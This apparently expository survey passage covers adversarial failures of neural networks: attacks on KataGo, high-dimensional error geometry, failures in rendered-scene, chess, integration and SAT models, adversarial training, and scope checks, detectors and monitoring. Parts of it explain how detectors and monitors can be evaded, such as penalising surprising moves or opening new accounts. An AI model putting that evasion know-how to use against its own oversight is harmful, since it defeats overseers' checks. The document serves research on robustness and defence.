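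For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might pick rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the value of the game is 0. This player breaks even on average against an opponent who picks at random. But an opponent who always picks paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25, and no policy does better. The player's exploitability is therefore 0.25, which games against random opponents would not reveal, however many rounds were played.

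Calculating exploitability exactly requires finding the best possible opponent. Wang and colleagues note that this is feasible in some small games but not in Go. An adversarial policy's result gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best opponent does at least as well.

If Go players draw for colors, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the value of the game is 0.5, so exploitability cannot exceed 0.5. The cyclic adversary won 97.3 percent of its games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, which puts that program's exploitability at at least about 0.47.

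A failed attack gives no useful lower bound on a network's exploitability. Against the May 2024 network at the same number of visits, the adversary trained on its predecessor won only 3 percent of games, which is below the 50 percent that a useful bound must exceed. A newly trained adversary then won 75 percent, which raised the bound to 0.25. The network had not changed between the two tests, so it was already at least that exploitable during the first.

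Exploitability can also miss serious weaknesses. The adversary that won 47 percent of its games against the May 2023 network did not prove that network exploitable in this sense, because a perfect player would win at least half. The result still showed a serious weakness, because the network lost nearly half its games to an opponent that was not winning by good play.

Some researchers had expected strong Go programs to be hard to exploit. Wang and colleagues cite Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), who argued that results in real-world games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. If this held for KataGo, its ratings would be a good guide to its worst results. The cyclic adversary is a clear exception because it beats KataGo but loses to amateurs.

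### Rare errors in many dimensions

An attacker who can change an input only slightly needs an error close to that input. In spaces with many dimensions, even rare errors can be close to nearly all inputs.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, proved this for an artificial task in which a model must tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. Each point is equally likely to come from either sphere and is drawn uniformly from its surface. In 500 dimensions, one of their networks made no errors on 20 million random points, but a guided search restricted to the spheres still found points that the network misclassified.

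The theorem concerns the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. If the model gets a fraction $\mu$ of that sphere wrong and there are $n$ dimensions, this distance is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds with probability $\mu$.

The proof starts from the arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from the other points on the sphere. By a known geometric result, that arrangement is a single cap around one pole. In $n$ dimensions, a random point's height above the equator is usually only about $1/\sqrt{n}$, because the squares of its coordinates have a fixed sum. When $n$ is large, nearly all of the sphere's surface therefore lies close to the equator. A cap that covers even a small share of the surface has to reach almost to the equator, so it is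 close to most points.

With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1 percent, the average distance is at most about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten million, to one in a billion, raises the limit only to 0.27, which is less than triple.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that on this task, errors close to ordinary points show no signs of tampering, so a check for such signs would not detect them. They are simply the model's errors, most of which lie near some point that the model gets right.

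*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument to other classification tasks, including images with pixel values between 0 and 1. On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point is close to any set that is not too small, whatever the set's shape. So if a classifier assigns a large enough region to other classes, most points of a given class will be close to that region.

"Almost every point" here refers to points spread evenly over the sphere, but real data might gather in the small part that is far from any error. The density-ratio bound limits how much of the data can do so. If the data are nowhere more than $M$ times as dense as an even spread, the share of the data far from any error is at most $M$ times the share of the sphere far from any error. For natural images, $M$ could be enormous, which would make the bound weak.

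Other proofs need different assumptions, such as data spread evenly through a cube or produced by a smooth generator. *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) lists several of these assumptions and points out that images of real objects may not satisfy any of them.

Gilmer and colleagues found evidence of such a gap in a standard collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of the data but lay an average distance of 6.6 from it. An ordinary network with a similar error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of the digits does not force errors to be as close as the network's were. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, therefore treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classifiers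 are impossible.

These theorems do not carry over directly to Go, where an attacker can't just change a position slightly and has to reach it through legal moves. Rare errors can also be dangerous even when they are far from ordinary inputs. Turning a random ten-digit sum into one with a full-length carry requires changing between eight and nine of its 20 digits on average. By that measure, the imaginary adder's errors are far from most sums, but anyone who knows about them can type one in.

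## The same failure in models trained on a known data generator

Go could be a special case because KataGo's training data changed whenever its network did, so nobody can say exactly which positions it learned from, and because its opponent can steer the game toward positions it misjudges. A network that learns from a fixed generator and answers one input at a time has neither problem. If such networks also fail on inputs that their own generators can produce, the cause is broader than self-play or an opponent that steers the game.

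Researchers have found failures like this in networks that interpret pictures, play chess, integrate functions and solve logic problems. In the fairest tests, the generator is as likely to produce the failing input as any other, and the right answer is certain. In others, the generator would almost never produce the failing input, or could not produce it at all.

### Rendered scenes

Nugent and Deng wrote four generators that turn a list of numbers into a picture and its correct answer. Each number controls a feature such as the position of a chair or the direction of the light. One generator uses 25 numbers to draw a curved checkered surface, and the network must determine which way the surface faces at every pixel. Two others draw a furnished room, one using 13 numbers for a simple version and the other 69 for a full one, and the network must mark the pixels that belong to a chair. The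 fourth uses 49 numbers to draw people, and the network must locate their joints.

Every setting of the numbers is equally likely. The right answer is certain because the program that draws the scene also calculates it. Furniture never hides too much of a chair, and it never hides the people.

They trained five networks for each task, each on about 5 million random scenes, then searched for scenes that caused large errors. They used six search methods, each of which could try up to a million scenes per network. Plain random sampling, one of the six, missed most of the failures. On the surface task, the largest error it found averaged 8 degrees, compared with 43 degrees for the best searches.

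The gap was even wider in the full room. The researchers scored each picture by the average logarithmic penalty per pixel, so a network that answered "50 percent" everywhere would score 0.69. The worst score in a million random scenes was 0.028, which is excellent. The guided searches found scenes that scored 1.91, far worse than answering "50 percent" everywhere. Each of these scenes is as likely as any other single scene, but scenes this bad are so rare that none appeared in the million random draws.

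An earlier experiment by Madan and colleagues used a similar design with less accurate networks. They rendered about half a million pictures of objects from 11 categories, with a random camera position and one to four random lights. They then searched for small changes to the camera or lights that would make a network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly. Against a standard image network, changing the camera settings worked in 71 percent of cases, with an average change of under 2 percent of the available range. Changing the lights worked in 42 percent. Three transformers did worse, with camera changes working in 85 or 86 percent of cases.

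These figures are less alarming than they look, because the networks classified only 58 to 82 percent of random test pictures correctly, even for objects they had trained on. A network that gets a fifth of its pictures wrong is likely to have an error close to almost any picture. Madan and colleagues also found that the errors were scattered across all camera positions with no clear pattern, which looks more like general inaccuracy than a hidden flaw in a reliable model.

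The right answers are less certain here too. The program records which object it drew, and the researchers chose the camera and light ranges to keep the object visible, but a visible object can still be hard to name from an odd angle.

A search can also take into account how likely each input is. In their work with houses and rockets, Booth and colleagues favored pictures that were likely under the generator and that brought the classifier close to a chosen level of confidence. They pointed out that leaving one class out of the generator would turn this into a search for errors, since any picture the classifier confidently put in the missing class would be a mistake. However, they mostly used the method to collect ambiguous pictures, so their work provides a way to find likely failures more than a record of them.

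### Two boxes of points

Madan and colleagues ran a second experiment with much more accurate networks. Each input was a list of numbers. They drew every number uniformly between −10 and 10 for the first class, and between 20 and 40 for the second. Any one of the numbers is enough to tell the classes apart, and all inputs within a class are equally likely.

The networks classified more than 99 percent of random points correctly. Yet with 100 numbers per point and 100,000 training points, the search found a misclassified point near every correctly classified point it started from. All the errors the researchers examined lay at the edge of their class, on the side facing the other class.

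A short calculation suggests why training missed that edge. A point in the first class comes close to the second class only if nearly all its numbers are high at once. The chance that all 100 numbers are even above zero is

$$2^{-100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}$$

so no training set will contain such a point. The network has to guess where the first class ends, and it can guess wrong without losing any measurable accuracy. As with the concentric spheres that Gilmer and colleagues studied, a region can be close to most points and still contain almost none of them.

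Larger training sets eventually helped, but the amount of data needed grew quickly. Going from 20 numbers per point to 100 raised it almost a hundredfold, and with 500 numbers, 10 million training points were not enough. Robustness also depended on the random starting weights. One network trained on 20-number points was fairly robust, with the search succeeding only about 14 percent of the time. When the researchers retrained it from different starting weights, the search succeeded 99 percent of the time.

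### Legal chess games and illegal replies

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether chess models follow the rules after every legal sequence of moves. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after the sequence $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the move that the model predicts. The model is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every legal sequence $s$ that leaves at least one legal move. In other words, its worst-case error must be zero when the standard is merely to play legally. The move does not have to be any good, and a short program can decide whether the model has failed.

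In each test game, the attacker played White and the model played Black, always making its most probable move. The games started from 1,000 different ten-move openings in the training data. On each turn, the strongest attacker ran the model on every legal move and picked the one after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. This attack needs only the model's output, so gray-box access is enough. For comparison, the researchers also had White play random legal moves, or the legal move to which the model gave the highest probability.

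The table shows how often models trained on random legal games failed. The last column counts only the games in which the strongest attack produced an illegal move.

| Training games | Strongest attack | Random moves | Model's own moves | Strongest attack, illegal moves only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500,000 | 99.6% | 95.4% | 41.9% | 84.2% |
| 2 million | 99.9% | 85.4% | 40.8% | 69.5% |
| 10 million | 97.2% | 67.3% | 17.2% | 44.5% |

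The model trained on 10 million games produced legal moves 99.86 percent of the time on ordinary test games. In about half of its failures against the strongest attack, the model declared the game over when legal moves remained. This breaks the rules, but it may reflect a problem with one symbol in the game record more than a failure to learn how the pieces move. Counting only illegal moves, the strongest attack succeeded in 44.5 percent of games, compared with 9.3 percent for random play and 6 percent when White followed the model's own preferences.

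In Balogh and Jelasity's breakdown, illegal moves and false endings account for only about 26 percentage points of the 67.3 percent figure for random play. Overlong games may explain much of the rest, because the training data excluded all games longer than 150 moves. Any longer game is therefore outside the support, and many of their models broke down suddenly beyond that point. The strongest attack depended less on length, since its games averaged only 52 moves after the opening.

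If the generator picks evenly among legal moves, each move the attacker made was exactly as likely as any other legal move in that position. This does not hold for models trained on human games. The strongest attack beat a model trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess only about 39 percent of the time when play started from a normal opening. When Balogh and Jelasity replaced the opening with 60 random legal moves, which produced positions people would almost never reach, the success rate rose to 86 percent. They suspect that the model had seemed sounder from normal openings because it tended to bring the game back to familiar positions.

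They did not retrain any model on the games it had lost. Training on more random games did help, although most of the improvement does not show in the totals for the strongest attack. With 20 times as many games, the share with an illegal move fell from 84 to 45 percent. The researchers also trained the model to report the position of every piece alongside its next move. With 10 million games, it learned to report the board almost perfectly, but it apparently made little use of this information when choosing a move, since the strongest attack still succeeded 97.6 percent of the time.

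The chess experiments remove the shifting training data that makes KataGo hard to analyze, but they keep an opponent who steers the game. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method that sets up difficult positions directly. It tests TiZero, a program that plays simulated soccer, by making small changes to a starting position and keeping the versions in which TiZero falls furthest short of a reference player. One of the weaknesses it exposed involved the offside rule. These positions are possible in the game, but that alone does not establish how likely they were in TiZero's training.

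### Integrals with ordinary coefficients

Symbolic integration is the task of finding a formula whose derivative is the given one. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) examines a transformer that Lample and Charton had trained for this task on computer-generated problems. On three public test sets, at least one of the model's top ten answers was right for 95.6 to 99.6 percent of the problems. A standard algebra program can easily check an answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original problem.

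Welleck and colleagues tried some of the simplest problems in calculus, such as

$$\int k_1\cos(k_2x)\,dx = \frac{k_1}{k_2}\sin(k_2x) + C$$

The network integrated 30 cos(39*x*) correctly. For 17 cos(83*x*), it answered sin(83*x*)/17, but the coefficient should have been 17/83. All the coefficients in this test were at most 100, a range that covered 99.4 percent of the positive whole numbers in a large sample of the training data.

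Even so, the network's first answer was wrong for 28 percent of the cosines, 30 percent of the exponentials and 46 percent of problems of the form $kx^{42}$. It made no mistakes on logarithms, where it only had to copy the coefficients into a fixed pattern. The cosines and exponentials require dividing one coefficient by the other, which it had only partly learned.

The generator could produce 17 cos(83*x*) as well as 30 cos(39*x*), and the first looks no stranger than the second. But the space of formulas is so large that training covers each type of problem thinly. Welleck and colleagues suggest that many different rules could fit such sparse data, and that the network may not learn the simple one.

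The network also often failed to integrate sums of functions that it could integrate separately. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so anyone who can integrate two functions can integrate their sum. When the researchers added together simple functions that the network had integrated correctly, it got 29 percent of the sums of two functions wrong and 60 percent of the sums of four. For sums of two powers, such as $x^{209} + x^{764}$, the failure rate was 85 percent, but that result is weaker evidence because training rarely included such large numbers.

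To find more failures, Welleck and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm. It makes small changes to a set of problems, keeps the ones that the network gets wrong, and picks a varied group of them to change again. It found that the network could integrate $2x^{42} + 21$ but not $2x^{42} + 22$. When the problem was simply the constant −33, whose integral is −33*x*, the network answered

$$x^2 + x - (x+16)^2 = -31x - 256$$

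Some of the algorithm's other discoveries were unfair tests, including problems whose answers require special functions that never appeared in training. The researchers reported these separately, as gaps in the generator's coverage.

The network's confidence barely indicated whether it had found a correct answer. On one group of simple problems, the researchers collected its 500 most probable answers. The top answer had an average probability of 94 percent when none of the 500 was right and 92 percent when at least one was.

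Welleck and colleagues did not try retraining the network. *Func-JEPA* (2026) later tested the same network on new problems. The network solved 90 percent of 30 hard integrals, which needed techniques such as substitution, but only 69 percent of 300 others. Many of those 300 had larger coefficients than was usual in its training data, so the failures include problems both inside and outside the usual range. SymPy, a conventional algebra program, solved over 99 percent of the 300 and all 30 hard integrals.

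Conventional programs also tend to fail in a more obvious way. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) points out that the original comparison between the network and commercial software treated timeouts and wrong answers as the same. The commercial programs sometimes timed out, but only the transformers gave wrong answers.

Two other studies from 2025 found similar fragility under less controlled conditions. *ASyMOB* (2025) turned a small set of mathematics problems into more than 35,000 by changing numbers and adding symbols. Language models did worse on the variants, although the best models lost less accuracy. These are general models, with no known generator to define the support of their training data.

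*Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) studied networks trained on generated formulas to recover a formula from data points. Slight changes in the scale or sampling of the points could make performance collapse. But those changes took the data outside the training distribution, so the tests measured how well the networks handle unfamiliar inputs.

### Logic formulas and routes

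Some problems are so hard that even checking a model's answer can take a long time. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) avoided this by starting from problems with known answers and changing them only in ways that keep the answer known.

One of their targets was NeuroSAT, a network that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. A formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause offers several alternatives. For example,

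$$(a \text{ or } b \text{ or not } c) \text{ and } (a \text{ or } c)$$

is true whenever $a$ is true. An attacker can delete $b$ from the first clause or add it to the second, and $a$ will still solve the formula. In general, anyone who knows one solution can add and remove alternatives freely, as long as each clause keeps at least one that the solution makes true.

NeuroSAT classified 89 percent of ordinary test formulas correctly. Random changes lowered this only to 86 percent, but changes chosen to fool it lowered it to 50 percent. Altering 0.2 percent of the alternatives was enough to make the network misclassify more than half of the formulas that had a solution. The attacker used the network's weights to choose its changes, which requires more than gray-box access.

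It is less clear that NeuroSAT's generator could have produced the altered formulas. The generator adds random clauses until a formula has no solution. It keeps that formula as an unsolvable training example and removes the last clause to get a solvable one. Every solvable training formula can therefore lose all its solutions when a single clause is added, which is possible only if at least one variable has the same value in all of them. The attack does not have to preserve that property, so some altered formulas may be legal but outside the generator's support.

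Geisler and colleagues see a general dilemma in generating problems this hard. A fast generator has to build each problem around an answer it already knows, which may leave out the harder problems or give away the answer through an irrelevant pattern. A generator that covers all the problems must solve each one it draws, which is slow. A known generator can therefore cover a much narrower range of problems than the task its designers had in mind.

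They also attacked networks that plan a round trip through a set of cities. Here they had to add cities without losing track of the shortest route. For a new city $Z$, the detour between two existing cities $A$ and $B$ is

$$d(A,Z) + d(Z,B) - d(A,B)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two cities. Suppose that the smallest detour for any pair is between $P$ and $Q$, and that these are neighbors on the old shortest route. Skipping $Z$ turns any new route into an old one, so every new route is at least as long as the old shortest route plus the smallest detour. Putting $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$ achieves exactly that length, so it gives the new shortest route.

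One network predicted whether a route of a given length existed on maps of 20 to 40 cities placed at random in a square. When such a route existed, adding five cities made the network answer incorrectly in most cases. The generator produces all arrangements of a given number of cities with equal probability, so an altered map that stays within the square and has no more than 40 cities is as likely as any other map with the same number of cities.

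A second network, which proposed the route itself, failed less badly. After the attack, its routes were a little over 2 percent longer than the best ones, which is roughly how a simple hand-written rule performs on ordinary maps.

*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes later work on these planners, such as generating harder training problems as the solver improves, or combining several networks to do better on both ordinary and difficult problems.

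### Training on the failures

The obvious remedy is to add the failures to the training data, as KataGo's developers did with ring positions. Results have been mixed, both there and elsewhere. Madan and colleagues added 20,000 misclassified points to the 100,000 that one of their networks had trained on, but the search still found an error near every point it started from. They say this is expected because the new points come from the same distribution and so only make the training set slightly larger. That explanation seems incomplete, because the added points were all failures, which random sampling would almost never have produced.

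Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT for ten more rounds on data that included altered formulas. Its accuracy under attack rose from 50 to 54 percent, while a network trained on 10 percent more ordinary data stayed at about 50. Training on the altered formulas also slightly raised NeuroSAT's accuracy on unaltered test formulas.

Nugent and Deng went further by running the search throughout training. Their algorithm, Simple-PAT, builds each batch of 256 scenes from 32 random ones and 224 chosen by 16 parallel searches. Each search keeps a normal distribution over the numbers that define a scene. It draws 14 scenes from this distribution, measures the network's errors on them, and shifts the distribution toward the scenes with the largest errors. The network then trains on the same scenes, so the search adds little computation.

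Every 40 steps, the algorithm replaces the four least useful searches, meaning those that find only small errors or have drifted too close to another search. On the surface task, the algorithm drew 176 times as many training scenes from the most heavily sampled thousandth of the space as uniform sampling would have.

To compare the results, Nugent and Deng tested each network on the worst scenes found for it and for every other network on the same task. This pooled the results of 150 million trials per task. The table compares Simple-PAT with uniform training on the same number of scenes.

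| Task | Worst error, uniform | Worst error, Simple-PAT | Reduction | Median error, uniform | Median error, Simple-PAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Surface direction | 43.4° | 27° | 1.63-fold | 0.89° | 1.7° |
| Chairs, simple room | 4.78 | 2.16 | 2.22-fold | 0.0000055 | 0.000019 |
| Chairs, full room | 2.50 | 0.87 | 2.87-fold | 0.000019 | 0.000056 |
| Human joints | 742 mm | 389 mm | 1.91-fold | 16 mm | 27 mm |

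Simple-PAT cut the worst error by a factor of 2.11 on average (geometric mean). It also beat two methods that draw random scenes and give more weight to the ones the network does poorly on. Compared with the best alternative for each task, it cut the worst error by a factor of 1.75 on average.

This is a real improvement, but the remaining failures are serious. An average joint error of 389 millimeters puts the joints far from their true positions. In both rooms, the worst score is still above 0.69, so a network that predicted 50 percent for every pixel would have done better. The typical error also rose, though it stayed small.

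In the full room, the worst of a million random scenes scored 0.064 for the networks trained with Simple-PAT and 0.028 for those trained uniformly. Lower is better, so anyone who relied on ordinary random testing would have picked the uniformly trained networks, even though they were less robust.

Simple-PAT may have worked better than the retraining by Madan and colleagues because it kept searching for failures as the network changed. A fixed set of failures comes from an old version of the network, and the next version can fail on other inputs. The two experiments also differed in their tasks, networks and amount of data, so comparing them cannot establish that the continued search made the difference.

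### Why a worse scene may still exist

The errors in the table are only the largest that anyone found, and how much a search finds depends heavily on the method. In the simple room, even a much stronger form of the kind of search that Simple-PAT uses in training found a worst score of only 0.072 against networks trained with Simple-PAT. Another method found 1.71 on the same networks. If Nugent and Deng had tested only with the familiar method, they might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

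The design of the generator can hide failures too. In an early version of the simple room, the colors depended on the other settings in a scrambled way, so moving a chair slightly could change its color unpredictably. Direct searches against the Simple-PAT networks found an average worst score of 1.13, but scenes borrowed from searches against other networks raised it to 3.11. The scrambled colors had kept the direct searches from finding these failures. After the researchers made the colors independent of position, the two figures were much closer, at 1.77 and 2.16.

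More searching cannot remove the doubt entirely. Nugent and Deng prove this by imagining a network that never makes a mistake and a search of any length run against it. They then imagine a second network that is wrong only in a small region containing none of the scenes the search examined. The same search would get exactly the same results from both networks, so those results could not be used to distinguish the flawed network from the perfect one.

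A guarantee would require a limit on how sharply the error can change between similar scenes, so that testing a fine enough grid would bound the error everywhere in between. Nugent and Deng had no such limit for their networks, and a grid with just ten values for each of 69 numbers would contain $10^{69}$ scenes.

A good result for one network also doesn't show that another trained the same way will do well. When Nugent and Deng repeated the surface task with 15 Simple-PAT networks, the median worst error was 24.5 degrees, but two networks had errors above 40 degrees. On the scenes that caused those errors, the other networks were off by an average of 15.7 degrees.

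## What different scope checks would accept and refuse

If retraining leaves some failures in place, a scope check might keep the failing inputs away from the model. A position from the annotated cyclic game can be used to compare different checks. Just before move 189, KataGo's ring is nearly surrounded, and the program is about to miss its last chance to save it. Even a near-beginner might have found a saving move, so KataGo would probably win if a check refused this position and handed it to a person.

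Nobody appears to have published a test of the following checks on Go, so the verdicts are inferences from how each check works and from related experiments.

| Scope check | What it computes | Verdict on this position | Ordinary positions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Whether every move obeyed the rules | Accept | None |
| Support | Whether self-play could ever produce the game | Accept | Almost none |
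| Likelihood | How probable the moves are in self-play | Probably refuse | Many, if weak players use the program |
| Known attacks | Whether the board resembles a recorded attack | Refuse | Depends on how broadly it defines a ring |
| Confidence | How sure KataGo is of the result | Accept | Most positions in close games |
| Player's record | Whether the opponent's results fit one level of skill | Accept in a first game, refuse later | Almost none |

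### Legality and support

A legality check replays the game and confirms that each stone went on an empty point and that no move broke the rules on suicide or repetition. It accepts every move in the cyclic game. It refuses nothing in ordinary play, but it would still catch a corrupted game record.

A support check accepts a game if the self-play generator gives it a probability above zero. It would accept nearly every legal position on a standard board, including this one, but refuse a game on a 25-by-25 board.

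A stricter check could accept a position only if that exact position appears in the stored training data. It would almost certainly refuse the position with the ring, but also nearly every other position at that stage of a game, because two Go games hardly ever match for 188 moves.

### Likelihood under self-play

A likelihood check measures how well a game fits KataGo's self-play. KataGo's own moves reveal little, since its policy head usually gives them high probabilities, so the check should concentrate on the opponent's. One simple measure is the average surprise per move,

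$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(m_i)$$

where $m_1, \dots, m_n$ are the opponent's moves and $P(m_i)$ is the policy head's probability for each. A move with a probability of 1 in 2 counts as 1 bit of surprise, and a move with a probability of 1 in 1,000 as about 10 bits. The cyclic adversary opened badly and then mostly played close to the edge, so its average would probably be high enough for a refusal.

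Weak players also make surprising moves, however. Suppose that an attacker makes 80 natural moves, each with a probability of 1 in 2, and 20 strange ones, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The attacker's surprise averages 2.8 bits per move, while an honest beginner whose moves each have a probability of 1 in 8 averages 3 bits. Any threshold on this average that refuses the attacker also refuses the beginner. An attacker who knew about the check could also train with a penalty for surprising moves, though nobody has measured how many wins the attacker would lose by doing so.

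The closest published experiment is in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), a study of simulated robots by Gleave and colleagues. The researchers recorded the activity inside a victim's network while it played a normal opponent, fitted a statistical model to it, and measured how likely the network's activity was under that model when the victim faced other opponents. Adversaries produced the least likely activity, slightly less likely than an opponent moving at random. In most of the games, other normal opponents produced activity almost as likely as the original opponent did. But in sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, they produced activity as unlikely as random play did, so a check strict enough to refuse random play would have refused them too.

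The researchers did not turn this measure into a working check, and their adversaries were not trained to evade it. They also found that strange opponents were often harmless. Robots that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of their games in sumo and in a game where one robot blocks another's path, but up to 30 to 50 percent in a penalty shootout. In the first two games, a check that refused every strange opponent would mostly refuse games that the victim would have won.

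Hiding part of the input can work better than refusing it. In the blocking game, one victim lost to its adversary 86 percent of the time, but won 99 percent when the researchers hid the adversary's position from it. Hiding the position also made the victim do worse against a normal opponent, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 percent. A Go program cannot use this defense because it needs to see its opponent's stones to play.

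### Detectors for known attacks

A developer could train a classifier to separate recorded attacks from ordinary games. It could read either the board or the few channels inside KataGo's network that respond to rings. Wang and colleagues found those channels but did not test them as a detector. Since the position before move 189 comes from a recorded attack, a classifier trained on such games should refuse it.

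A trained classifier's response to the next attack is much less certain. KataGo's retrained networks learned to handle the rings they had practiced on and then lost to new ones. A classifier trained on the same few kinds of ring could have the same gaps, although recognizing a ring may be easier than playing around it correctly.

A hand-written rule might generalize better, because all the cyclic attacks share a shape that a program can define. But a rule that refused every loop would interrupt much normal play, because the stones around an ordinary eye also form a small loop, and players often surround a few dead enemy stones in their own territory. Setting a minimum size for the ring or the group inside it would reduce these refusals, but an attacker could then try to stay below that minimum.

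The rule would also have to define when stones count as connected. The atari adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained relies on rings held together by bamboo joints. A rule that counted only touching stones as connected might not detect such a ring until KataGo connected the joints, which is too late. Any ring rule would accept the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring.

The patch against early passing is the closest thing to a hand-written check that anyone has tested on KataGo, although it restricts the program's moves rather than its inputs. It stopped only the attack it was written for, but it did little to weaken KataGo's play, even when the program searched. With 2,048 visits each, the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one.

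### Confidence and consistency

A confidence check lets KataGo move only when its estimated chance of winning is close to 0 or 100 percent. In games like the annotated one, the estimate is usually above 99 percent, so the check would accept those positions. It would refuse most positions in an even game, where an estimate near 50 percent is correct and KataGo plays very well.

The check could instead flag a sudden drop in the estimate, but this would usually come too late, because the estimate often collapses only after KataGo can no longer save the ring.

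A more promising approach is to check whether the program's outputs on related inputs agree. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, this way. It rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). If its recommended move is best, playing that move should hardly change the rating. Across 400,000 positions from a database of chess games, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.03 percent. In one master-level game, the recommended move was a blunder that cut Black's estimated chance of winning from 68 percent to zero.

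Fluri and colleagues were looking for errors, but their figures suggest how often a check that refused inconsistently rated positions would interrupt games. If a program moves 40 times in a game and each position has a 0.2 percent chance of being refused, the check interrupts about 8 percent of games. Many of the refused positions would be ones the program had misjudged, though not necessarily ones where it would have played a losing move. When the program searched eight times as many positions, the number of inconsistencies fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A guided search for positions that Leela rated differently after a rotation or reflection found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

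If a program gives different answers when the board is rotated or reflected, at least one of them is wrong, but it can also give the same wrong answer every time. KataGo averages its move probabilities over rotations and reflections by default, and it still loses to the cyclic attack. It would probably rate the ring as safe whichever way the board was turned, so a consistency check would accept the position too.

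### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm rate that looks tiny for one position can be large for a whole game. Suppose that a check wrongly refuses 0.1 percent of ordinary positions, and that it examines 125 positions per game, one for each of KataGo's turns. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.999^{125} \approx 0.12$$

so the check interrupts about 12 percent of ordinary games. To interrupt only 1 percent, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.008 percent per position. The errors might not be independent. If they cluster in a few unusual games, the check interrupts fewer games, but it may make the program nearly unusable for the people who play them.

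Rare attacks cause a second problem. Suppose that a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of ordinary games, and that one game in 10,000 contains an attack. A million games then include 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 99. The other 999,900 games produce 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.01$$

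or about 1 percent. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one game in 10,000, or less than one position in a million.

The value of a detector like this depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person glances at the board and lets the game continue, 100 false alarms for each attack may be acceptable, but few players would tolerate that rate if every alarm ended the game.

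### Monitoring a player's record

The adversary that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, which no ordinary strong player would do. A monitor could look for this mismatch by comparing each opponent's results against KataGo with their results against other players.

This check would not need many games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits is about 655 Elo points above the best human, who should therefore win only about 2.3 percent of games. The chance of three straight wins would be about 1 in 90,000, and a novice should almost never win. Pelrine's winning record against the KataGo bot on KGS would have stood out almost immediately, even though Pelrine is a strong player with no novice record to reveal the attack.

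Monitoring can also make an unreliable detector much more useful. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker who attacks in every game. Each alarm from the detector in the previous example multiplies the odds that the account is an attacker's by 0.99/0.01, or 99. After one alarm in one game, the probability is about 1 percent. After two alarms in two games it is about 50 percent, and after three in three it is 99 percent. This assumes that false alarms are independent from game to game, which may not hold, since an honest player with a strange style could trigger one every time.

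The monitor would refuse very few ordinary players if it allowed for handicap stones. It would also flag anyone secretly using a stronger Go program, which might be welcome on a public server. But it needs some results before it can act. In an attacker's first game, it would accept the position before move 189, and KataGo would lose. The attacker could then open a new account. Monitoring is therefore most useful where a few losses are tolerable and new identities are hard to get.

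### Whether refusing is easier than answering

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, when attackers make limited changes to ordinary inputs, the difference in difficulty between refusing a hard input and answering it correctly is smaller than it seems.

Suppose a detector answers an ordinary input $x$ correctly and, for every altered version of $x$ within distance $\varepsilon$, either gives the same correct answer or refuses. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never refuses and still answers correctly when $x$ is changed by up to $\varepsilon/2$.

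The classifier first runs the detector on the altered input and copies its answer if there is one. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches within distance $\varepsilon/2$ for any input that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because $x$ itself is that close. Whatever the search finds lies within

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

of $x$, so the detector's answer to it must be correct. A similar argument turns a classifier that withstands changes of $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector that withstands changes of $\varepsilon$.

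The proof applies to deep networks, but the search it requires is usually far too slow to run. Tramèr uses the result to judge whether claims about detectors are plausible. One image detector supposedly handled 75 percent of images correctly under changes of up to 2.9 units. If so, the slow classifier would handle 75 percent under changes of up to 1.45 units. The best known classifier managed only 30 percent under changes of that size. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Attackers who adapted to such detectors have often defeated them completely.

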